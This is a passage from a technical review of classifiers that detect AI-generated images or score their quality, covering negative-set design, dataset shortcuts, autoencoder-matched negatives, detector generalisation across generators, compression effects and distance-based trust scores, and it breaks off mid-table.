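Image space is much harder to cover than a line, however, and a web collection contains few pictures that are almost right. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that random natural images are not very informative as outliers on MVTec-AD, a dataset of manufacturing defects, and that the approach performs poorly when anomalies are very subtle. An extra finger in a portrait is a subtle anomaly, and a classifier can learn to separate portraits from lorries and landscapes without learning to detect it.

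#### A classifier between two domains

In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Image Generation* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2022), real images of one other kind make up the whole negative set. The paper studies GANs that have learned to generate faces from 70,000 portraits and then adapt to a new kind of image, such as sketches, babies or people in sunglasses, from only ten examples. To follow quality during the adaptation, Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier C on balanced sets of real images from the source domain (the portraits) and the target domain (for example, babies). They then averaged its output over 1,000 generated images:

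p_t = E[C(G(z))].

By this measure, all the methods they compared reached similar quality, though those that did the most to preserve variety got there more slowly. They measured variety separately and concluded that the better methods are the ones that lose it more slowly.

The classifier estimates the ratio between the target and source densities, which is a sensible measure of how far a generator has moved from ordinary portraits towards a target domain such as babies. But an image that belongs to neither domain has almost no density under either. If a face has sunglasses that have melted into its cheeks, an ideal classifier's score would depend only on how common such faces are among people in sunglasses relative to ordinary portraits. The dark lenses probably favour the target domain, so the score would be high. A trained network might output something else, since it had no such examples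 to learn from.

The finding that the methods produce similar quality could therefore mean only that they all learned to draw sunglasses. If a tenth of the images are broken but score 0.95 like the others, the mean is still 0.95, so averaging would not expose the problem either. The classifier can also give lower scores to good images. If the source portraits already include some babies, a flawless picture of a baby could plausibly come from either domain, so it scores lower than one with exaggeratedly babyish features.

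### Damaged real images

Researchers can make negatives that are much closer to the real data by damaging real images. Sinha and colleagues cut photographs into patches and shuffled them, blanked out regions, or combined parts of different pictures. The altered images keep much of their local texture but lose their overall structure, so a discriminator can reject them only by how their parts fit together.

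In their GANs, the negatives are a mixture of the generator's images, with share λ, and damaged images with density r(x). The ideal output becomes

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + λq(x) + (1 − λ)r(x)).

A shuffled photograph has p(x) = 0 and scores 0. Sinha and colleagues prove that the best generator is still the one that matches the real data, given unlimited data, large enough networks, and damaged images that never overlap with real ones. But a perfect generator's images would score 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.67 for λ = 0.5, instead of the usual 0.5.

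Each alteration was tested twice with BigGAN on CIFAR-10, once with the altered images added to the real training data and once with them added to the negatives. The table gives the resulting FIDs, where lower is better. Without any alteration, the FID was 18.64.

| Alteration | Added to the real images | Added to the negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled patches | 98.09 | 12.61 |
| Parts of two images stitched together | 108.69 | 13.97 |
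| Region blanked out | 79.72 | 14.69 |
| Region replaced with part of another image | 90.81 | 15.01 |
| Two images blended | 70.64 | 17.29 |
| Random crop | 20.02 | 15.05 |
| Horizontal flip | 16.65 | 124.32 |

A mirrored photograph of a car is as plausible as the original, so using flipped images as negatives penalises the discriminator for accepting good images, which does great harm. Flipped images help when they are added to the real data instead.

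These figures measure the generators, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the discriminator judges samples. Sinha and colleagues also compared the discriminator's outputs for real images and shuffled versions of the same images. The difference was close to zero for an ordinary BigGAN, so its discriminator could hardly tell the two apart, even though it had helped to train a good generator. When the negatives included shuffled images, the difference was typically about 10 in log-odds, or a factor of about 22,000 in the density ratio. The benefit probably depends on the data, since adding shuffled negatives improved FID only from 38.14 to 37.24 on a dataset of celebrity faces.

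#### Corruptions that should count as ordinary data

Mildly damaged images are harder to label as outliers or ordinary data than shuffled ones. In *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability*, Techapanurak, Dang and Okatani (2021) applied 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to CIFAR-100 images. They trained one object classifier to recognise the corrupted images as ordinary examples of their original classes and another to treat them all as outliers. Both classifiers became better at detecting images from other datasets but worse at recognising clean images. Accuracy on clean images fell from 79.2% to 76.6% when the corrupted images were treated as outliers. They conclude that some corrupted images should count as outliers and others as ordinary data.

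Their solution is to give each corruption a label between full confidence in the original class and equal probabilities for every class. They take a classifier trained only on clean images and measure its accuracy on each of the 75 corruptions. If it recognises 60% of the images after a certain blur, the new network learns to give each image with that blur a probability of 0.6 for its original class and to divide the other 0.4 equally among the remaining 99 classes. A corruption that makes recognition impossible gets nearly equal probabilities for every class, like an outlier in outlier exposure.

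With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the new network detected 86.0% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 25.2% for a standard network and 42.8% for one trained with outlier exposure. Its accuracy on clean images stayed at 79.2%. Outlier exposure did slightly better when CIFAR-10 was the ordinary dataset. The type of corruption made a large difference. Used alone, elastic distortion gave 77.9%, while 13 of the 15 types gave less than 40%.

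Techapanurak and colleagues grade damage by whether a network can still recognise the object, not by how good the picture looks. Their method would treat a slightly blurred portrait as nearly ordinary because it is still recognisable, but someone scoring image quality would want to mark it down. The same corruption can therefore belong in the positive set for one purpose and in the negative set for another.

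### Shortcuts in the GenImage benchmark

By the 2020s, many researchers were training detectors, which are classifiers meant to recognise AI-generated images from many sources. The negative examples were usually images generated by several models, and the positive examples were photographs gathered separately. Sets built this way can differ in ways unrelated to how the images were made. A feature that separates the two sets but is irrelevant to quality is called a shortcut.

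In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found two shortcuts in GenImage, a large benchmark that pairs ImageNet photographs with images from seven diffusion models and one GAN. The photographs are JPEG files, most of them saved at quality 96, and JPEG compression leaves slight traces in the pixels. The generated images are PNG files, which use lossless compression. The photographs also come in many sizes, whereas each generator produces squares of one fixed size.

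Grommelt and colleagues tested whether detectors use the compression traces by first compressing the generated test images. The detectors then mistook many of them for photographs, and the one trained on BigGAN images classified all of them as real at a quality setting of 95. But compression might also have erased the traces left by the generator, so they next tested a detector on photographs of faces, which contain no generator traces. This detector, trained on images from the commercial generator Midjourney, classified 80.5% of the photographs as real when they were uncompressed, 94.8% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression.

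The density-ratio formula predicts this behaviour. In GenImage, compression traces are more common among the real images, so even an ideal classifier would use them.

The detectors' mistakes on photographs reflected the size shortcut. The detector trained on BigGAN's 128-by-128-pixel images correctly classified most photographs but did worse on very small ones, while the Midjourney detector made more mistakes on large ones.

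Grommelt and colleagues then trained new detectors on photographs saved at quality 96 and on generated images compressed to the same setting. In tests where the generated images were compressed at quality 95, average accuracy across generators rose from 53.9% to 67.2%. They also matched image sizes for three generators that produce 512-by-512-pixel images, which reduced the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for a ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a Swin-T, a newer kind of network. The test conditions differed slightly, because the corrected detectors were tested on compressed versions of the PNG test images.

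However, detectors trained on images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy on images from Wukong, a generator that produces images of the same size. The earlier detectors had presumably relied partly on size to recognize Wukong's images. Grommelt and colleagues warn that other differences remain. For instance, Stable Diffusion was trained on a collection of photographs other than ImageNet, so a detector might still learn the difference in style between the two collections.

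### Matched copies

Instead of correcting one difference after another, Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, make each negative from a real photograph. Their method relies on how latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion work. An encoder compresses images into a smaller array of numbers, the diffusion process works on these arrays, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. The encoder and decoder together form an autoencoder. For every photograph x in the positive set, the negative set contains

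decoder(encoder(x)).

The copy has the same content, size and proportions as the photograph and looks almost identical to it, but it has passed through the decoder. Every image that the model generates passes through the same decoder, so a detector that learns the decoder's traces should recognise generated images even though it never trained on one. The copies are also faster to make than generated images because they skip the diffusion process.

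Rajan and colleagues compared this with a leading detector that used the same photographs but took its negatives from text prompts. Those negatives were all 256 by 256 pixels, while many of the photographs were larger. The older detector had learned to associate shrinking with real images and enlargement with fake ones, so resizing a picture could change its classification. The new detector was much steadier. It caught 99.5% of images from Playground, a latent diffusion model, and 76.4% after random compression, resizing, blur and colour changes. The older detector's rate fell from 82.1% to 24.3%. The new detector also needed less data. Its basic version caught 83.4% of generated images when trained on only 1,000 real and 1,000 negative images, compared with 46.5% for the older detector, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

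Rajan and colleagues trained a detector without any photographs. The positives were 100,000 abstract images from short graphics programs, and the negatives were copies of those images made with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. With a threshold adjusted on separate images, the detector correctly classified 85.0% of real photographs and artworks and at least 98% of the images from each of six generators.

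Matching works very well for detection, but it makes the score almost useless as a measure of visible quality. It removes differences that are irrelevant to detection, including most of those a viewer would care about. A detector that has never trained on a photograph cannot have learned how many fingers a hand should have. It would reject a near-perfect copy of a beautiful photograph and accept a badly exposed original.

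#### Remaining differences

The copies do not share every property of the originals. Some of Rajan and colleagues' photographs had traces of compression in .webp, another lossy format, and the autoencoder did not reproduce those traces. The detector learned to associate them with real images, so compressing a generated image as .webp made the detector rate it less likely to be fake. Compression had much less effect on the detector trained on abstract images.

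In *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) found a second difference: autoencoder copies contain more high-frequency content, such as sharp edges and fine texture, than the photographs they come from. They suggest that JPEG compression had removed this content from the photographs and the autoencoder put it back. An existing frequency-based detector caught 93% of the copies, but far fewer after Chen and colleagues removed a little of the highest-frequency content.

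Their remedy has two steps. They replace the highest frequencies of each copy with those of the original photograph, then blend the result with the original:

x_mix = r x_real + (1 − r) x_copy,

where r is a random number between 0 and a chosen maximum. A negative example may thus be partly a real photograph. Compared with plain autoencoder copies, and with the same network and training settings, average accuracy rose from 86.2% to 95.5% on GenImage and from 62.8% to 74.3% on Chameleon, a collection of images from the internet.

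*A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) instead gives the copies more of the generator's traces. It passes each photograph, with no part missing, through Stable Diffusion's inpainting model, which normally fills in missing parts of a picture. The model regenerates the whole image with the same content. Because this involves the diffusion process, the copies also contain traces at lower frequencies.

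#### One autoencoder or several sources

A detector trained on copies from one autoencoder may miss images from a generator that uses a very different autoencoder. FLUX, a newer diffusion model, compresses images into 16 channels, while most versions of Stable Diffusion use four, and Rajan and colleagues' best detector detected only 25.9% of FLUX's images. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) reproduced the method and also found that it works well for generators that share the autoencoder but poorly for others.

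Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, add copies from a second source. They shrink each photograph to a quarter of its width and height, then enlarge it with SRGAN, a GAN that fills in plausible detail. A detector trained on autoencoder copies did better on images from diffusion models than one trained on SRGAN copies, but worse on images from GANs. Their averages over 18 generators were 91.0% and 88.3%, respectively.

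A single detector trained on both kinds of copy did not reliably keep the strengths of training on each alone. In theory the mixture should work, because an ideal classifier would use the combined density. Li and colleagues blame conflicting training signals. They compared the weight changes computed from each kind of copy and found an average cosine similarity of 0.015, with negative values in 14 of 50 batches. An average so close to zero suggests that the two tasks are mostly unrelated, so the evidence for an outright conflict is modest.

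They therefore trained two detectors separately and added a small network to combine them, which reached 94.6%. Their improvement over Chen and colleagues' method depends strongly on the pretrained network. With DINOv2, average accuracy rose from 81.3% to 91.0%, and most of the gain came from GAN images. With the newer DINOv3, it rose only from 90.9% to 94.6%, because the better pretrained network already made up for much of what the single source of negatives lacked.

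### A worked choice for handwritten digits

Suppose a developer wants to score generated handwritten digits, using the white-on-black digits of MNIST as the positive set, and the generator's digits are slightly too blurry. The table lists how a classifier trained with each negative set would score four test images. The scores are predictions from the density-ratio argument, not experimental results. "Unclear" means that training would hardly constrain the classifier's output.

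| Negative set | Blurred digit | Handwritten letter | White noise | Invented symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | High | High | Low | High |
| The generator's current digits | Low | Probably high | Possibly high | Probably high |
| Digits from all stages of training | Low to medium | Probably high | Low if the earliest samples resemble noise | Medium |
| Photographed house numbers | High | High | Unclear | High |
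| Blurred and shuffled digits | Low | Probably high | Unclear | Probably high |
| Varied natural photographs | Probably high | Probably high | Probably low | Probably high |
| Autoencoder copies of the digits | Probably low | High | Unclear | High |
| Handwritten letters | Unclear | Low | Unclear | Probably low |

A classifier trained against the generator's current digits might give noise a high score because it has learned to penalize blur, and noise isn't blurry. A classifier trained against digits from all stages of the generator's training might give an invented symbol only a medium score, because half-formed digits can look like invented symbols. Autoencoders often soften fine detail slightly, so a classifier trained against their copies would probably reject a blurred digit too.

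The prediction for natural photographs is the least certain. In the closest experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues used natural images as outliers for a classifier of house-number digits, and it learned to flag letters and emojis. That suggests a lower score for letters than the table gives. But their network also had to tell the ten digits apart, and its digit images were colour photographs. MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background, so easy to distinguish from photographs that a classifier might never need to learn their shapes.

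No single row handles all four images, so it is natural to combine several rows. A reasonable mixture would contain the generator's own digits, heavily blurred and shuffled digits, some noise, and letters. The letters need the same stroke width, size and centring as the digits, or the classifier will use any differences in these as a shortcut.

Some letters look like digits. Suppose that 10% of both the real and the generated digits are zeros, and that the negatives are one-tenth letters and nine-tenths generated digits. If the 26 letters are equally common and a handwritten O looks exactly like a zero, then images that look like a zero make up 9% + 0.4% = 9.4% of the negatives. The ideal score for such an image is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.094), or about 0.52. An X, which never occurs among the digits, scores close to 0. The O's much higher score is correct, because nothing in the image shows that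 the writer meant a letter.

The developer should reserve invented symbols for testing, because they give some indication of how the classifier will treat a fault that nobody thought to include in training. Testing on held-out letters and blurred digits shows only whether the classifier has learned the faults it trained on.

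## 2020 to 2026: fixed classifiers meet new generators

A new generator tests a classifier in the same way as the invented symbols, because the generator's flaws were not in the classifier's negative set. Many researchers would still prefer to keep one classifier fixed while generators change. A fixed classifier needs no retraining, and if it worked on new generators, it could score models from different years on the same scale.

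The first large test was encouraging. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained a detector on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 ProGAN images, then tested it on ten other generators. They randomly blurred or JPEG-compressed some training images, which usually improved detection on new generators. They measured average precision, which is 100% if every generated image ranks as more fake than every real one, and about 50% for a random ranking. The detector scored 99.6% on StyleGAN, 84.5% on BigGAN and 92.6% on average. Without any changes, it also scored 99.1% on StyleGAN2, which came out after they had written the paper.

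More variety in the training images raised average precision from 81.3% with two object categories to 91.4% with 16, but going from 16 to 20 brought no further gain. Wang and colleagues concluded that the generators of the time shared some systematic flaws.

A viewer would not notice most of those flaws. When Wang and colleagues sorted each generator's images by the detector's score, the BigGAN and StarGAN images that scored as more real looked somewhat better. For the other generators, they saw little connection between score and visual quality, so they think the detector mainly learned low-level traces.

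In *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020) tested existing detectors separately on new generators, new datasets and edited images, and judged them not yet robust enough for real use. *Towards Universal GAN Image Detection* (Cozzolino, Gragnaniello and colleagues, 2021) also found that most detectors had limited robustness and generalised poorly.

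### "Real" as the default class

*Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) retested the ProGAN detector on images from diffusion models and reported its accuracy on real and generated images separately.

| Source of the generated images | Real images classified correctly | Generated images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.6% | 62.9% |
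| GauGAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| Latent diffusion model | 99.6% | 3.1% |
| Guided diffusion model | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| DALL-E mini (autoregressive) | 99.6% | 4.9% |

Overall accuracy on the last three is about 52%, close to chance, because the detector classified almost every image as real, including the generated ones.

Ojha and colleagues attribute this to how the detector learned to separate ProGAN images from photographs. GAN images often contain a faint repeating pattern, which shows up as bright dots in their frequency spectrum. The detector can separate the two by checking for this pattern alone, so training does little to teach it what photographs look like. "Real" then becomes what they call a "sink" class, which includes any image without the pattern, such as the diffusion images they examined.

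As a simplified example of how an unfamiliar image gets a high score, suppose that the classifier uses only a faint grid, which appears in 99% of ProGAN images and 1% of photographs. Images without the grid are 99 times as common among photographs as among ProGAN images, so they score 0.99. If a new generator never produces the grid, all of its images score 0.99, even those with obvious errors, such as a portrait with three eyes.

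The detector's internal features support this explanation. Ojha and colleagues plotted them for images from ProGAN and a diffusion model, and for the photographs used to train each. The ProGAN images formed a tight cluster, while the diffusion images and both sets of photographs were mixed together in a looser one.

Moving the cutoff between "real" and "generated" can help with GANs, where the ranking is often good even when the cutoff is wrong, but it does not solve the problem. On StyleGAN, one version of the detector had an average precision of 98.5%, but its accuracy was only 69.2% with a cutoff chosen on ProGAN images. Ojha and colleagues then chose the best cutoff for each test set using its labels, which a real user would not have. Accuracy on StyleGAN rose to 93.1%, but on latent diffusion images it was still only about 63%.

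Frozen detectors also miss images that people recognise as generated. For *MIRAGE*, Xia, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected images from websites and kept only those on which three trained annotators and the website's own label all agreed. The detector from Wang and colleagues caught 60.6% of the generated images in a test set from the same sources as the benchmark's training data, but only 17.6% on a website outside those sources. It classified the rest as real, although all three annotators had recognised every one as AI-generated. An image that this detector scores as real may therefore not convince a viewer.

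### Pretrained features

Ojha and colleagues proposed using features from a network that had not been trained to separate real images from generated ones. They chose CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, and left its weights unchanged. Its features are not specialized to one GAN's traces, so they may still contain other differences useful for detecting generated images.

Their simpler method stores the CLIP features of the ProGAN images and the photographs, then gives a new image the label of its nearest neighbour. If φ(x) is the feature vector of image x and d is the cosine distance, the verdict is "generated" when

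min d(φ(x), φ(fake)) < min d(φ(x), φ(real)),

where each minimum runs over the stored images of that kind. Their other method trains a single linear layer on the same features.

Over 19 test sets, the best nearest-neighbour version, which takes a vote among nine neighbours, was 84.3% accurate, and the linear layer was 81.4% accurate. The versions of the older detector reached 64.7% and 69.6%. On latent diffusion images, the two new methods reached 91.3% and 94.2%, although the only generated images in their training data came from ProGAN.

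The improvement came from keeping CLIP's features fixed. When Ojha and colleagues trained the whole CLIP network to detect ProGAN images, average accuracy was 60.6%, lower than with the fixed features. The choice of features also mattered, since features from networks trained on ImageNet did not work well.

Even so, the new methods were sensitive to how a generator was used. Images from the same latent diffusion model were much harder to detect when it used guidance towards the text prompt. Nearest-neighbour accuracy fell from 91.3% to 72.0%, and the linear layer's fell from 94.2% to 73.8%.

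Later detectors have nearly solved this set of tests. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 97.3% for a detector whose generated training images again came only from ProGAN. This shows that a detector can generalise from one GAN to a range of other generators, but most of those tested date from 2022 or earlier.

### Training on more generators

Another remedy is to add more generators to the negative set. In the grid example, suppose half of the negatives now come from a diffusion model that never produces the grid. About 50.5% of the negatives then lack it, so an image without the grid scores 0.99/(0.99 + 0.505), or 0.66. The grid alone now separates real from generated images poorly, so the classifier has to learn something else to reduce its loss.

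The evidence that small additions to the training data help is mixed. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained 11 detectors on ProGAN images alone and then on images from both ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4. Adding the second generator made the detectors better at recognising real images, but often worse at catching generated ones. The accuracy of the best detector, SAFE, rose only from 79.2% to 79.9%.

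*Fleet* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the detector with a few images whenever a new generator appears. The network divides its features into eight groups, and training encourages some groups to respond to real images and others to generated ones. Unfamiliar generated images tend to activate the groups meant for real images, which is the default-class problem again, so the update penalises that activation. The update also includes 1,000 older training images so that the network retains what it has learned.

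The tests covered 64 generators. The detector caught 76.1% of generated images after an update with one example and 88.2% after one with ten, while classifying at least 97% of real images correctly. Much of the detector's success seems to come from the examples and the pretrained network. On eight difficult generators, ordinary fine-tuning of the same network with the same older images reached 91.4% average accuracy, compared with 93.3% for the full method.

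Updating the classifier takes about 30 minutes on eight graphics cards, which is little compute for detecting fakes. But an update can change the score of the same image, so scores from before and after it are no longer on the same scale. This removes the main advantage of using a frozen classifier to measure quality.

### Newer generators and images from the web

The tests by Li and colleagues included recent GANs and diffusion models, face-swapping tools, and images from social media and AI art sites. SAFE, still the best overall, correctly identified 96.8% of real images but only 63.0% of generated ones. It identified 16.4% of the generated images from social media and 8.5% of those from art sites. Many detectors identified none of the face swaps made with some tools, which is less surprising because much of a face-swapped picture is a genuine photograph.

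The CLIP-based detector from Ojha and colleagues identified the most generated images, 71.5% on average, but it also classified more than a quarter of the real images as generated.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,975 images that users of social media or a free detection service had flagged as possibly manipulated, so its images are closer to what a journalist might encounter. Three published image detectors had reached AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on their original test data, but on these images they reached only 0.52 to 0.56, hardly better than chance.

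Two of these detectors made opposite errors. NPR, which looks for patterns among neighbouring pixels, detected only 29% of the fakes. The CLIP-based detector detected 99.9%, but only because it classified practically every image as fake. A detector may therefore default to either "real" or "fake", depending on its features and where its decision boundary lies.

Further training on 60% of the new images substantially improved only one of the three detectors, NPR, whose AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.73. The CLIP-based detector still classified everything as fake. The best commercial detector reached an AUC of 0.90 and an accuracy of 82%. Chandra and colleagues point out that people often submitted images because they could not judge them by eye, so the collection is probably harder to classify than a random sample from the web.

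Wang, Liu and colleagues assembled a newer collection of 64 generators, including 20 commercial models. The best frozen detector in their comparison, PLM, caught 76.6% of the generated images on average and classified 99.8% of the real ones correctly. But its detection rate varied widely between generators. PLM caught 99.0% of images from FLUX.2 and 98.6% from HunyuanImage 3.0, both released in 2025, but only 0.1% from Google's Imagen 4 and none from CogView4. A new generator is not necessarily hard to detect, and it would be difficult to predict from an average which ones will be.

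General-purpose chat models that accept images were not trained as detectors, but they can also miss generated images. *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven of these models could tell real images from fake ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct on 99.6% of the real images and 58.2% of the generated ones. GPT-4o did best overall, at 94.2% and 90.4%. When asked to explain their verdicts, these models often cite visible mistakes, such as misspelled lettering. Their classifying an image as real may therefore be better evidence of visible quality than a pixel-level detector's verdict, but they may also have overlooked a mistake.

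### Resized and recompressed files

Unlike laboratory images, images from the web may come from unfamiliar generators, and websites have often resized or compressed them. Either difference can make a detector fail, so a fair test changes only one at a time.

To measure the effect of editing, Li and colleagues compressed all of their test images as JPEGs at quality 50, added slight noise to them, or halved their size and enlarged them again. The table gives the average share of generated images that four of the detectors caught.

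| Detector | Unedited | JPEG compression | Noise | Halved and enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 63.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 16.2% |
| AIDE | 67.0% | 1.5% | 22.4% | 27.4% |
| CLIP-based (Ojha and colleagues) | 71.5% | 33.0% | 58.7% | 66.6% |
| ProGAN-era detector (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) | 11.6% | 17.2% | 2.6% | 1.8% |

After compression, SAFE classified every image as real. Its average precision fell to 48.7%, about the value for a random ranking, so a different cutoff would not have helped. Compression had apparently removed the traces that SAFE relied on, and it classified images without them as real. Compression affected the CLIP-based detector less, probably because its features depend less on fine pixel patterns. The oldest detector was the only one of the 11 to detect more generated images after compression, perhaps because its training included compressed images, but it detected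 few in any condition.

Developers can also cause such errors when they prepare images for a detector. SAFE normally crops each image. When Li and colleagues resized the images instead, its accuracy on real images fell from 96.8% to 63.3%, while its accuracy on generated images barely changed. Anyone comparing scores from two laboratories needs to know whether each one cropped or resized its images.

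A detector's apparent failure on a new generator may be due to the history of the image files. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the same detectors on two collections of images from one generator, FLUX.1-dev, the first from the benchmark by Li and colleagues and the second from a public dataset. PLM detected 99.0% of the images in the first collection and 0.1% in the second. SAFE's detection rate fell from 95.7% to 0.0% and AIDE's from 90.1% to 1.5%, while the CLIP-based detector's fell only from 82.1% to 51.1%.

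These drops closely resemble the effect of JPEG compression in the table, so compression or resizing of the second collection is a plausible cause, although the prompts and generator settings may also have differed. Both collections came from the same generator, so its novelty cannot explain the difference. To test the effect of compression, one could generate new images, save them losslessly, and then compress copies of them.

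Compression traces in GenImage led detectors trained on it to classify uncompressed files as fake. A quality score based on such a detector would be higher for a generator whose samples were published as JPEGs.

### Ranking generators with a frozen detector

Suppose a developer ranks generators by the share of their images that a frozen detector classifies as real. The table shows the result for five generators and three of the detectors that Li and colleagues tested. All three detectors were trained on the same images from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4.

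| Generator | NPR | SAFE | CLIP-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3GAN | 91.6% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| DALL·E 3 | 78.8% | 98.2% | 24.8% |
| Midjourney v6 | 46.2% | 2.8% | 19.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 10.3% | 8.3% | 9.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2.8% | 0.2% | 13.4% |

R3GAN is the best generator according to NPR and the worst according to the CLIP-based detector, so these columns cannot all measure visual quality. More likely, each detector learned different traces of its two training generators, and a generator scores well when its images lack them. If so, the ranking mostly reflects how far each generator's images are from the detector's training set, in the features the detector uses.

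In the newer collection, PLM classified 98.6% of images from CogView2, an early text-to-image model, as real, compared with 1.0% of images from FLUX.2. A developer who used PLM to measure sample quality would conclude that image generation had become much worse. The CLIP-based detector ranked the two models in the opposite order, classifying 9.5% of CogView2 images and 25.9% of FLUX.2 images as real.

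A detector can also lower a generator's score because of harmless traces in its images. If a new model reuses the decoder of a generator whose images were in the detector's training set, its own images may contain traces the detector recognizes, however good they look. A competitor with a different decoder would score higher even if it drew hands less accurately. The error becomes more serious when the detector's score is also used as a reward for training generators, because removing the traces then raises the reward more than improving the images does.

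Some evidence suggests that distance from known fakes is related to image quality. Ojha and colleagues compared latent diffusion images by how close their CLIP features were to those of ProGAN images. The closest ones tended to look less realistic than the farthest ones. The latent diffusion images all share a generator, decoder and file format, so differences in visible flaws are more likely to show up. But the comparison relies on a few example images, without ratings from independent viewers.

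A developer can at least test a ranking before trusting it by running two detectors with different kinds of features, which takes little compute. A reversal like R3GAN's is a clear warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two detectors trained on the same images may miss the same flaws.

### Checking whether a sample is in range

Before using a score, a developer could check whether the image is similar enough to the training data for the score to mean anything. The nearest-neighbour detector already calculates the necessary distances. Suppose held-out photographs and ProGAN images are usually about 0.1 from their nearest stored neighbour. If a new image is 0.60 from the nearest photograph and 0.61 from the nearest ProGAN image, the detector classifies it as real, although it resembles neither. A more cautious detector would give no verdict whenever the smaller distance exceeds a limit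 chosen using held-out images.

A single distance can be misleading if some features vary much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each difference relative to the usual spread of the data. For a feature vector y, with μ and Σ the mean and covariance of the real images' features, its square is

E(y) = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ).

*Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues, 2026) uses this quantity to score generated images directly. It subtracts the quantity's average over real images and divides by its standard deviation to get a realism score R. A higher R means the image is less typical of the real data.

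In the earlier example with real data from N(0, 1) and negatives from N(2, 1), E is x², which has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2 over the real data. At x = −10, R is (100 − 1)/1.41, or about 70, although the ideal classifier's output there is almost exactly 1. At x = 2, the centre of the negatives, R is only 2.1. A check on whether a sample is in the classifier's range should also measure its distance to the negatives, since a sample close to either training set is in range. The classifier would then score x = 2 at 0.12 and abstain at x = −10.

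#### Unseen combinations of attributes

Demirel and colleagues developed their score for a harder problem, in which a user requests a combination of attributes that never occurs in the training data. For example, the data may contain blond people and people with glasses, but no blond people with glasses. The generated images then can't be compared with real images of the requested kind. A realistic image can also be wrong, if it shows a blond person without glasses.

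They therefore check each attribute separately. For attribute k, they average the features of all real images with a given value v, such as "glasses", and measure the distance dₖ(y; v) from the generated image to that average, again adjusted for the usual spread. If t is the requested value, the margin is

Mₖ = dₖ(y; t) − min dₖ(y; v),

where the minimum runs over the other values. If an image is at distance 3 from "glasses" and 8 from "no glasses", the margin is −5, so the image is closer to what the user requested. They standardise these margins on real images and average them over the attributes to get a faithfulness score F. The final trust score is T = R + F, where lower is better, and the system abstains when T exceeds a threshold.

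They also prove that no score based only on the observed data can certify that a generated image is completely faithful to a combination missing from that data. The data alone cannot determine what real images of that combination would look like. For example, blond people with glasses might differ from other people in some way that doesn't appear in images of blond people without glasses or of people with glasses and other hair colors.

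Comparing one attribute at a time is still possible under a condition called reference coverage. The data must include a reference combination, such as a person with none of the listed attributes, and, for each attribute, examples that differ from the reference only in that attribute. If every blond person in the data also wore glasses, nobody could tell which features belonged to the hair and which to the glasses.

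One experiment used photographs of celebrities with four yes-or-no attributes. The generator trained on only five of the 16 possible combinations, namely the reference and the four with a single attribute. Another experiment used microscope images of cells, where each unseen combination of cell type and genetic treatment would require a laboratory experiment to observe. In both, selecting images by trust score improved their match to held-out real images. The selected cell images also preserved the cells' real structure better. One set of features for cell images failed because it gave different images nearly the same representation.

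The system can also apply the score before an image is finished. A small network converts the generator's internal state into the features the score needs, so the system can stop generating a poor image early and save the remaining computation.

#### What the check can miss

Demirel and colleagues test distances as a measure of sample quality, not as a way to decide when a detector is reliable. How well distances would work for the second purpose depends on the features used to compute them. In the ProGAN detector's own features, diffusion images were mixed with photographs, so a distance check would fail to flag the diffusion images, and their false scores would be accepted.

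The check therefore needs other features, such as CLIP's, but these may be insensitive to the traces the detector relies on. Compressing a picture of a dog hardly changes what it shows, so its features might stay well within range even though the compression causes the detector to misclassify it. A developer would need to test the check on images where the detector is known to fail, including compressed copies and images from generators left out of training.

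Abstention also changes what a generator's average score means. If a detector abstains on 90% of a new generator's images, the average covers only the 10% most similar to the training data. A generator with many strange failures could then score well because the detector abstained on the failures. Reports should give the abstention rate with the score, but a high rate does not show that the generator is bad, since it may only be new.

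## 2024 to 2026: classifiers retrained for each generator

Training a new classifier on each generator's own images avoids the main weakness of a frozen detector, because the negative examples then contain the flaws of the generator under test. But a retrained classifier can separate generated images from photographs so well that its accuracy is useless for ranking generators. This happened in 2016, when pixel classifiers identified early GANs' images almost perfectly, and it still happens even though generators have improved greatly.

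In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?*, You, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of network to distinguish photographs from the output of leading diffusion models. For ImageNet, they trained each network on 100,000 photographs and 100,000 generated images and measured its accuracy on another 50,000 of each. As a control, they trained the networks to distinguish two sets of images from the same generator.

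| Images to separate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
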